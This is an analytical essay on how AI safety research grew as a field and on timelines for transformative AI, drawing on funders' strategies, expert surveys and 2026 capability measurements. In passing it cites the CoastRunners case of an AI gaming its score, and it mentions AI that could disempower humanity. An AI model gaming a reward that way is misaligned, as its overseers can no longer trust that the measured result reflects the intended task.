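A field needs people willing to join it, and many AI researchers in 2016 wanted to avoid the subject. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled watching all four of the White House's AI symposia that summer and noticing how often researchers insisted that talks cover only short-term issues.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, came out the same summer and suited such people better. Olah (2016) introduced it in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complaining that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and calling for work grounded in real machine-learning research. A doctoral student could set up a simulated room full of vases, run an experiment and publish the result at an ordinary conference, without first persuading a supervisor that superintelligence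 was coming. Karnofsky wrote that the paper showed what sorts of research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund, so researchers could also use it to judge which projects might get money.

Karnofsky had complained in May that the organisations working on AI risk had few people with much experience in mainstream machine learning. He wanted leading researchers in that field to take charge of the technical problems, but thought the field's culture gave them little incentive to do so. He believed philanthropists were well placed to change this, because they could support a field steadily for years before it produced anything.

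In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, asked his audience to imagine two worlds. In one, transformative AI comes as a surprise and hardly anyone has spent a career thinking about it. In the other, professionals have been criticising one another's work on the subject for years. Dewey thought a good outcome much more likely in the second world, so his basic plan was to bring that world about.

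In a new research field, students need professors to supervise them, professors need students who care about the subject, and both need somewhere to meet. To meet these needs, Open Philanthropy made large grants to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, held a workshop for grantees and possible grantees, and planned a fellowship for doctoral students. Dewey had found it easier than he expected to agree with academics on problems that interested both sides.

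He thought this was also among the best ways to prepare in case advanced AI arrived early, because doctoral students already had many of the necessary skills. He was far less confident about preparing governments and companies for advanced AI. No academic field already trained people for that, and he admitted that Open Philanthropy wasn't sure how to build one.

Dewey had a practical reason for concentrating on growth. A funder can't rerun history to find out which grants helped, but it can count researchers. An easy measure can mislead, though, as the score did in CoastRunners. A funder that rewards growth will get more researchers, whether or not they are working on anything that matters. Dewey acknowledged that growth might turn out to be the wrong aim.

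He was too relaxed about what could go wrong. He said that if the worst that happened was that the field grew and the problems proved easy, "that seems pretty good". But a field can also grow around the wrong problems, or people trained in it can go on to speed up AI.

### Eighty percent of the value

Allan Dafoe, who helped to found the study of AI governance, estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the value of governance research lies in things other than the written product, such as the researchers' competence, reputation and contacts. In *AI Governance* (2020), he contrasted a "product model", in which funders pay for written answers to questions, with a "field building model". He thought the product model undervalued technical safety research too, but gave no figure for that.

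His example was international control of AI. He thought any plan written many years ahead would almost certainly fail, but that people would learn a great deal from trying to write one. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped Leo Szilard and others see early that the world would need a way to control them. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details nobody could have known in advance, including the negotiators' personalities. Advisers who had thought about the subject for years would have been more useful there than a plan from 1913.

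This account is persuasive for diplomacy, where experts have to adapt what they know to each new situation, but it is less clear that it applies to technical research. Someone who spends ten years on a mathematical puzzle that never arises in a real AI learns to do mathematics, but a physics degree might have taught the same skills without funding from a donor worried about AI. Someone who spends those years training neural networks and watching their goals go wrong learns things that a physicist doesn't know. The value of the researchers' training therefore depends partly on how closely the early work resembles the later work, and the sceptics doubted that the two would be similar. Dafoe himself said that the best way to build a field might still be to concentrate on doing good research.

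### Bioethicists, cryonicists and lawyers

Luke Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, looked at how other young fields had grown, seeking ones that resembled alignment research as it stood in mid-2016. He concluded in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) that philanthropists had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as paying for conferences, fellowships, courses and professorships, and that these often worked.

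Muehlhauser examined bioethics most closely. In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised questions that American doctors mostly didn't want to spend time on. Philosophers and theologians took them up, with money from the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations among others. When government commissions and courts wanted experts on medical ethics in the following decades, the bioethicists were ready. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course on the subject. By 1984, 84 percent of schools did, and teachers used a textbook that bioethicists had written. Muehlhauser estimated that early funders had played a major role in these changes by spending $10 million to $20 million.

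The bioethicists' story closely fits Dewey's hope that experts would be in place before anyone needed them. But the bioethicists succeeded once judges and medical schools accepted them as authorities, whereas alignment researchers could gain the same acceptance and still not know how to make an AI safe.

Two other fields hardly grew. Cryonicists freeze people who have just died, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology want to build tiny machines that can assemble objects atom by atom. Both groups sought publicity before they had done much technical work, and both were rude about scientists in related fields. According to one cryonicist, specialists in freezing living tissue responded by keeping cryonicists out of their professional societies and threatening to boycott the only company that made suitable storage vessels.

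Muehlhauser was very unsure whether these quarrels had mattered, since both fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful. But people who worried about AI in 2015 had reason to fear a similar quarrel. They had a much-discussed book, warnings from famous people and few technical results, and AI researchers were already annoyed. Publishing experiments that those researchers respected was a sensible way to avoid one.

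The evidence has limits. Muehlhauser only skimmed many of his sources, and he chose cases partly because somebody had written a useful history of them, which people seldom do for a field that came to nothing. He also found that some fields grew mainly because of outside events. Free-market advocates spent decades cultivating academics, but the economic troubles of the 1970s also helped them, as did wealthy businesses that stood to gain from their ideas.

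### From a dozen people to a thousand

Alignment research did grow from the ten or eleven people at MIRI and Google DeepMind in 2016. By one estimate, organisations devoted to AI safety had about 300 technical staff in 2022, and another 100 people worked on policy and other non-technical subjects. By 2025 there were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff, almost three times the 2022 total. The estimate leaves out many academics and several Chinese groups, and it includes some policy staff who spend much of their time on other things.

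Olson (2026), in the March 2026 newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, still thought that everyone trying to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The number of people counted in 2025 would fill two or three planes. Training programmes expected to turn out between 2,000 and 2,500 more people during 2026, and many programmes accepted fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

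The field's technical staff grew by about 21 percent a year between 2010 and 2025, close to the rate that Ord's hundredfold return would need. At that rate, an hour of recruiting in 2014 would yield about eight hours of work by 2025, but only if the field grew entirely because of what its members did. The release of ChatGPT must have led many people to join who would have come even if no one had funded workshops in 2016.

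A later shortage is better evidence for an early start. By the spring of 2026 the field had plenty of keen newcomers but too few senior researchers to supervise them, so organisations turned away promising juniors. A funder can attract newcomers within a year or two of some striking event, but one who wanted people with ten years' experience in 2026 had to start by 2016. Some senior researchers could move in from the rest of machine learning, as Dewey had hoped, but evidently too few did.

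### Options on people and options on money

Field-building also has option value, which is the value of keeping future choices open. Trained people can change direction when they learn more. Some of the researchers who taught a simulated robot to do backflips in 2017 were using the same method on language models two years later. A donor who had paid for their training would not have needed to know in 2017 that language models would matter.

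Unspent money also has option value, and it is more flexible than money spent on training alignment researchers. If AGI turns out to be a century away, a donor who waited can buy vaccines instead, but a donor who paid for the training can't redirect that money. Ord agreed with Hanson on this point, listing money, along with political influence and supporters, among the flexible resources that people should build up early.

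Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a philanthropist who can invest money and may hear a "fire alarm" shortly before AGI arrives. The alarm reveals the date, and the philanthropist then spends all the remaining money. Although these assumptions favor saving, the paper concludes that donors should probably be spending more now. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* also models a donor who can give or invest, and treats both the date of AGI and the cost of making it safe as uncertain.

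A large sum is also hard to spend well at short notice. Open Philanthropy had already struggled to hire senior staff, and in 2026 only a few dozen people in the world worked full-time on choosing which AI safety projects to fund. A donor who had saved everything until then would have had to compete for those people, who had learned the job because others had started spending earlier.

However, donors can't control what the people they help train go on to do, as they could control money they had saved. Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy and wrote some of the best-known early safety research, then went on to run Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI in the world. Some people in the field think this was one of the best things that could have happened, and others one of the worst.

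### Growing around the wrong problems

An early field can also settle on the wrong problems and teach them to everyone who joins. The founders of bioethics, for example, tended to be more cautious about new treatments than doctors were, and less inclined to judge an action by its results. They influenced the first laws and court decisions and wrote the teaching materials, so generations of medical students learned their approach. Bioethicists later became more varied in their views, but the early decisions remained influential. If the founders of alignment research had the wrong picture of AGI, growing the field might only have spread the mistake.

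Fields can correct themselves, however. In the 1970s conservative donors in the United States paid for law firms organised by region. This tied the firms to local businessmen, who generally abandoned conservative principles that threatened their profits. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for one foundation explaining what had gone wrong. Several donors read it and moved their money to groups that worked on particular issues and competed for students in the universities. These groups were far more successful. The change is an example of Ord's course setting, and it depended on donors willing to pay for criticism of their own strategy.

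Alignment research changed course too. In 2014 MIRI and FHI accounted for nearly all the spending. By 2025 MIRI had turned to advocacy, and groups that worked mainly on the kind of theory it had pursued employed about eight of the field's 620 technical staff. Many more studied large language models or tried to work out what goes on inside them. So the early agenda did not prevent the field from changing, but the change came largely from newcomers with other interests. It is weaker evidence about whether people who had spent ten years on the old problems could switch to new ones.

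The field has made smaller mistakes of the same kind. Its training programmes select mainly for research ability, and by 2026 organisations were struggling to hire experienced managers and people to run such programmes.

### A book that might come out too late

By 2026 people were asking instead whether it was too late for field-building. Ord returned to the subject that March in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, arguing that experts disagreed too much for anyone to plan around a single date. His own median for transformative AI was 2038, but he thought it could reasonably come in three years or in a hundred. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting it early, gave a 10 percent chance that AI would take more than 25 years to match the best human experts at nearly every mental task.

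Ord agreed that people should prepare for an early arrival of advanced AI, and thought governments did far too little of this. But he suspected that people already working on AI risk focused on it too much and neglected projects that take five years or more, such as founding a field, finishing a doctorate or training students. Ord hadn't known what "AI governance" meant when he met Dafoe. About ten years later, the field had hundreds of practitioners.

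Ord used the example of a book, which takes about five years to go from first plan to any real influence on the world. He had once thought there was no longer time to write another, but he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five. If the book is worthless when AI comes first, it keeps 80 percent of its value in expectation. A book that would otherwise be twice as useful as the best quick project would therefore still be 1.6 times as useful in expectation. Ord's median also implies that a ten-year project would keep somewhat more than half its value. He noted a separate reason to prefer quick work, which is that fewer people were doing it now than would be later, and said this sometimes mattered more than the risk of finishing too late.

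A reader on an effective altruism forum agreed that people should allow for a wide range of dates, but thought most of them should still concentrate on the early ones. The reader thought there was a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. If projects must finish before that happens, a five-year project loses half its expected value.

The reader also thought that effort counts for more if AI comes soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem, the danger is greater, and plans are easier to make when the world has changed less. Work aimed at an early arrival also tends to stay useful if AI comes late, more than work aimed at a late arrival does if AI comes early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* disputes the claim that effort counts for more. It describes a world in which AI automates its own research by the end of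 2027, probably in one of the leading American laboratories, before governments have invested much in safety or reached any binding agreement. That world would badly need help, but most people would have very little time to provide it.

Ord's 80 percent depends on effort being equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Suppose instead that effort is worth three times as much if AI comes within five years. On Ord's odds, a project that pays off immediately then scores 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.4, while one that takes five years scores 0.8. The delay leaves the slower project with 57 percent of its value. On the reader's odds, it keeps 25 percent, so it would have to be more than four times as good as the quick alternative to be worth starting. Ord thinks, though, that it is not unusual for a person's best option to be several times better than the next.

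## How much lead time did each side assume, and how much was there?

Advice about when to start alignment research depends on when dangerous AI will arrive, how long people will have known its architecture by then, and how long the safety research will take. Hardly anyone in the dispute gave all three estimates. Below, "stated" marks what a person said outright, "inferred" marks what their other remarks imply, and a dash means they never said.

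| | Expected arrival | Warning time | Research time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng, 2015–17 | Perhaps hundreds or thousands of years away (stated) | "Plenty of time" (stated) | — |
| Robin Hanson, 2019 | At least a century away (stated) | Long, because progress is smooth and trouble starts small (inferred) | Shorter than the warning time (inferred) |
| Holden Karnofsky, 2016 | At least a 10 percent chance by 2036 (stated) | Up to 20 years if AI comes early, since its methods would resemble current ones (inferred) | A large part of 20 years, because fields grow slowly (inferred) |
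| Toby Ord, 2014 | Some decades away (inferred) | — | Could not tell (stated) |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2013–17 | — | Perhaps too short for better tools to help (stated) | Longer than the warning time (inferred) |

None of the five put a number on research time, although it can decide the matter by itself.

The predicted arrival dates differ enormously, but they don't explain all of the disagreement. In 2016, Yann LeCun and Nick Bostrom both thought any danger was a few decades off, yet they gave opposite advice. Hanson said he would want to start immediately if he believed in Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff, so the two differed mainly over how much warning there would be. Ord agreed with Hanson that most research would go better later. But he counted the decades he thought a movement needed to grow as part of research time, so he still wanted to start recruiting.

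### What AI researchers expected

These five had thought about the subject far more than most people in AI. Several surveys recorded what the others believed.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they approached replied. The median reply gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do most human professions at least as well as a typical person by some date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90 percent chance by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. But 115 of the 170 had attended one of two specialist meetings, on AGI and on the philosophy of AI, and such people are likely to take the prospect of such machines seriously. Only 29 came from a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI. Even in that group, as Karnofsky pointed out, the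 typical date for a 90 percent chance fell well within 200 years, which gives little support to Ng's "thousands of years".

Oren Etzioni distrusted this sample, so in 2016 he polled the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are senior researchers. He asked when people would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 fellows who answered, out of 193, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni concluded that the experts did not see a threat. But his figures hardly contradict the earlier ones. Someone who expected human-level machines in the 2040s and superintelligence a decade or two later would also have chosen "more than 25 years", as Stuart Russell did. That answer covers both 26 years and a thousand, and the right advice would be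 very different in each case.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) is the best of the early surveys, and both Yudkowsky and Hanson cited it. Grace and colleagues wrote in 2016 to everyone who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 of 1,634 replied. Together the respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, and a 10 percent chance within nine. Karnofsky's forecast was cautious by the profession's standards, since he gave at least a 10 percent chance, within 20 years, to something he considered easier to achieve.

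Grace and colleagues also came closer than anyone else to measuring the prematurity view directly. They showed some respondents Russell's argument about machines with incomplete objectives, then asked whether this was an important problem and how valuable it was to work on it "today" compared with other problems in AI. Seventy percent called it at least moderately important, but 63 percent called it less valuable or much less valuable to work on, 28 percent equally valuable, and about 8 percent more valuable. Since 70 and 63 add up to 133, at least a third of these respondents must have thought that the problem mattered but that other work should come first.

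Some of them may have had reasons unrelated to timing. About a quarter thought the problem was easier than others in AI, and someone could reasonably leave an easy problem to other people. Nearly half of all respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority than it had. Still, distant forecasts alone are a poor explanation for this combination of answers, because the same group saw a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2025. Unless the people who dismissed the work were those who expected human-level AI the latest, many researchers must have doubted that the work was useful yet or assumed there would be time for it later.

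The forecasts changed little for several years. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median answers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do 90 percent of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99 percent within 50. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a survey from late 2019 in which researchers gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. When AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, the date for a 50 percent chance was again 2060.

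By 2022, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had stayed the same, but their opinion of alignment research had changed. About 40 percent still considered the problem less valuable to work on than others, while 33 percent considered it as valuable and 27 percent more valuable. The view that alignment research was premature had therefore lost its majority among them a few months before ChatGPT came out.

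Forecasts moved much earlier when AI Impacts repeated its survey in October 2023. The questions were nearly identical to the earlier ones, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2,778 respondents gave machines a 10 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, which was thirteen years earlier than the 2022 group's date. More than half called alignment very important or one of the most important problems in the field, though they did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems. DailyAI reported that about 70 percent wanted safety research to get more priority, and that the forecast date for machines taking over every occupation had moved 48 years earlier, but only to 2116.

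Small differences between such dates mean little. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explained in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement. A thirteen-year shift on the same questions is harder to attribute to method, although the 2022 survey drew on two publication venues and the 2023 survey on six.

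The newest survey round, from December 2024, had over 1,000 respondents. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In 2016 Karnofsky had worried that the dates in these surveys might be too early, because enthusiasts might be more likely to reply, or too late, because respondents might overlook how fast money and people were entering the field. So far the second problem looks more serious.

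### Short and long timelines

By 2025, the terms "short timelines" and "long timelines" had changed meaning. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote that April that even "long" timelines had become short (Toner (2025), in *Rising Tide*). Before ChatGPT, Toner recalled, people with "short timelines" thought extremely advanced AI might arrive in as little as 10 or 20 years. People with "long timelines" answered that nothing suggested it would come in the next 30 or so, and that preparing for it was a waste of time. She thought both positions had been sensible.

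Some forecasts that now count as long timelines would once have seemed bold. Forethought's example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045, 20 years away when he gave it. In 2016, that date would have put him close to the people who wanted to start alignment research at once.

One reader of Toner's essay objected that the change had happened mainly among people in technology. When someone had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon take their jobs, they laughed and said not in their lifetimes. Toner's two camps also leave out LeCun and anyone else who accepted a date a few decades off but still saw nothing useful to do. But her account is a fair test for people like Hanson, who objected only that AGI was too distant, and most experts who follow AI closely have since moved to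 dates too early to support that objection.

### When did the architecture become known?

There are at least three reasonable answers to how much lead time there was. In June 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, the network design inside today's language models. Anyone could build one from the paper. But the team had designed it mainly for translation, and nobody could have told from the results that it would lead anywhere near AGI.

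In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a transformer trained to predict the next word that could attempt translation, arithmetic or simple programming after seeing a few examples. Earlier that year, OpenAI researchers had shown that such models improve predictably with more data and computing power. An attentive specialist now had good grounds to think that this design might lead to much more capable systems. But GPT-3 seems not to have changed most specialists' expectations, since the median forecast was 2060 both in late 2019 and in mid-2022.

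ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the next survey showed the thirteen-year jump. GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, probably contributed as well.

The design existed from 2017, an alert person could have recognised its importance in 2020, and the profession recognised it in 2022. Someone who accepted the argument that alignment research was premature and trusted the consensus would have started in late 2022 or 2023, so 2022 is the fairest of the three dates for judging how the advice to wait would have worked in practice.

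A sceptic could argue for a fourth date, September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models intensively on problems with checkable answers. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that a broad index of AI performance has risen two to three times faster since these models appeared. If this training is an essential part of the design, people who knew only about large transformers in 2022 did not yet know the whole architecture.

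### What AI can do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half of the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, mostly in software, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued for another year, the horizon would reach roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

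Models are much weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told reporters this did not surprise him.

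The headline figure of 27 hours also needs careful interpretation. Wiblin cites METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks models complete half of the time overall, they always succeed at about a third, sometimes succeed at another third and never succeed at the rest. The scale is based on how long the tasks took people who were new to them. An employee who already knew the software might need only a tenth of the time in some cases, which would reduce 27 hours to less than three.

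The question of remaining time is most pressing in AI companies' own research, since AI that speeds up this research brings later systems closer. METR examined this from inside one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR also said it was significantly uncertain how to interpret what it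 had seen.

People at AI labs tend to agree that little time is left. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, says the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Early in 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030.

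Todd compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months and found that company leaders, who have products to sell, had been only a little too optimistic. What they expected within six months took between six and eighteen. Nearly everyone else, including professional forecasters, expected slower progress than there was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions made in spring 2026 by panels of experts, top forecasters and members of the public. They predicted how long a task a model would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, and the panels' medians were all between 3 and 3.5 hours. According to Todd, a model had already reached three hours in April. Most forecasters did correctly expect that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output, which is where Hanson had told people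 to look.

### How long remained

Nobody has yet built an AI that could disempower humanity, so any figure for the total lead time is a forecast. Three current forecasts cover most of the range of informed opinion.

The earliest date is from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, roughly meaning an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The other two dates are Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI and Erdil's 2045, both given before METR's November findings.

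Counting in whole years, the warning time comes to:

| Architecture known | So far (to 2026) | If danger comes in 2027 | In 2038 | In 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 10 | 21 | 28 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 6 | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 23 |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 21 |

The choice of starting date matters more the sooner dangerous AI arrives. Moving the date from 2017 to 2022 halves the warning time if dangerous AI arrives in 2027, but shortens it by less than a fifth if the arrival is in 2045.

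The forecast for 2027 deserves some suspicion. Three months earlier, in August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and a forecast that moves so far in three months can move back. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and said their modelling might contain errors. Their simpler methods, which extrapolate separate trends, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but several rest on the same reports from Anthropic, so they are not very independent. An excellent AI researcher is also not necessarily dangerous, though it would be if it had bad goals or quickly built something that did.

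Even so, the assumptions of the people who wanted to wait have held up poorly. For Hanson's estimate of a century to be right, AGI would have to arrive in about 2119, 74 years after Erdil's date for a somewhat lesser achievement. For Ng's forecast to be right, it would have to arrive even later. He expected plenty of time after the problem became clear, and only four years have passed since ChatGPT made it clear to most of his profession.

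Karnofsky's forecast runs until 2036, so it cannot have failed yet, and if anything it now looks too low. His belief that early AI would use methods close to those of 2016 has held up well, since today's systems are still neural networks that learn from data and rewards. Ord's plan needed a couple of decades for growth. An hour of recruiting in 2014, growing at 20 percent a year, becomes nearly 80 hours of work by 2038 but only about 11 by 2027.

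Yudkowsky was right that researchers would not agree on a signal until late, since forecasts had still not moved in 2022. But capable assistants arrived years before any AI that could take over, which is closer to what Karnofsky had expected in 2013 than to what Yudkowsky had. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (a discussion of Ord's views) contrasts Yudkowsky's old picture, in which one program rewrites itself before anyone can react, with the present, in which thousands of researchers and AI systems work together and the systems take over one part of the job after another. That leaves people some time to respond, though possibly not much.

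The lead time, counted from the start of safety work, was much longer than the warning time. If dangerous AI comes in 2027, people who began when MIRI turned to the problem in 2003 will have had 24 years to work on it, those who began with the first large donations in 2015 will have had 12, and those who waited for ChatGPT will have had five.

Whether five years is enough depends on how long the research takes, which nobody estimated. Nobody yet has a method that developers can rely on to align systems more capable than people, so the research needed more than four years after the release of ChatGPT, even with several hundred people working on it and experienced researchers already in place. If dangerous AI arrives at the end of 2027, the rest of the work has to fit into about a year, and Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to manage it. If it arrives in 2038, research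 that started in 2022 and took 15 years would finish with a year to spare.

### The best case for the sceptics

A sceptic can answer that the decisive architecture for dangerous AI is not yet known. If so, the warning time has not begun, and every row of the calculation starts too early. Some evidence supports this. Models are bad at the judgements that lead to new research ideas, such as which experiments are worth running, and they have not yet invented an important new architecture. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so it may not be general. LeCun has long held that language models will not lead to human-level AI.

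Similar arguments about particular missing pieces have failed before, however. In October 2025 many people said AI agents could not do serious work without the ability to keep learning on the job or some other major architectural improvement. Within two months programmers were leaving whole projects to them. As far as Wiblin could tell, more data and computing power had been enough, without any progress on the supposed obstacles. A missing design would also be less reassuring now than in 2015. AI systems now do part of the research, so the search for the design may be shorter than when only people were looking. The interval between finding it and using it at full scale could also be very short, because companies already own the computers.

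A sceptic can instead accept one of the dates for the architecture and say that the interval was long enough. If Ord's or Erdil's median is right, even a person who waited for ChatGPT had between 16 and 23 years, enough time to finish a doctorate and then spend a decade or more on the problem, with real systems to experiment on. This defence is stronger than Ng's because it doesn't require AGI to be centuries away, but it does require the later dates to be right. Ord himself estimated about a one in five chance that transformative AI would come within five years, so anyone relying on a long interval accepts that risk of running out of time.

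They could also try to lengthen the interval. Companies and governments decide how fast to build, so they partly control the arrival date. LeCun assumed this when he remarked that people can simply decline to build an unsafe machine. *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement signed by employees, says society may need to "buy time" for security measures and oversight, and asks the United States government to support an international effort to make that possible. It argues that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist yet.
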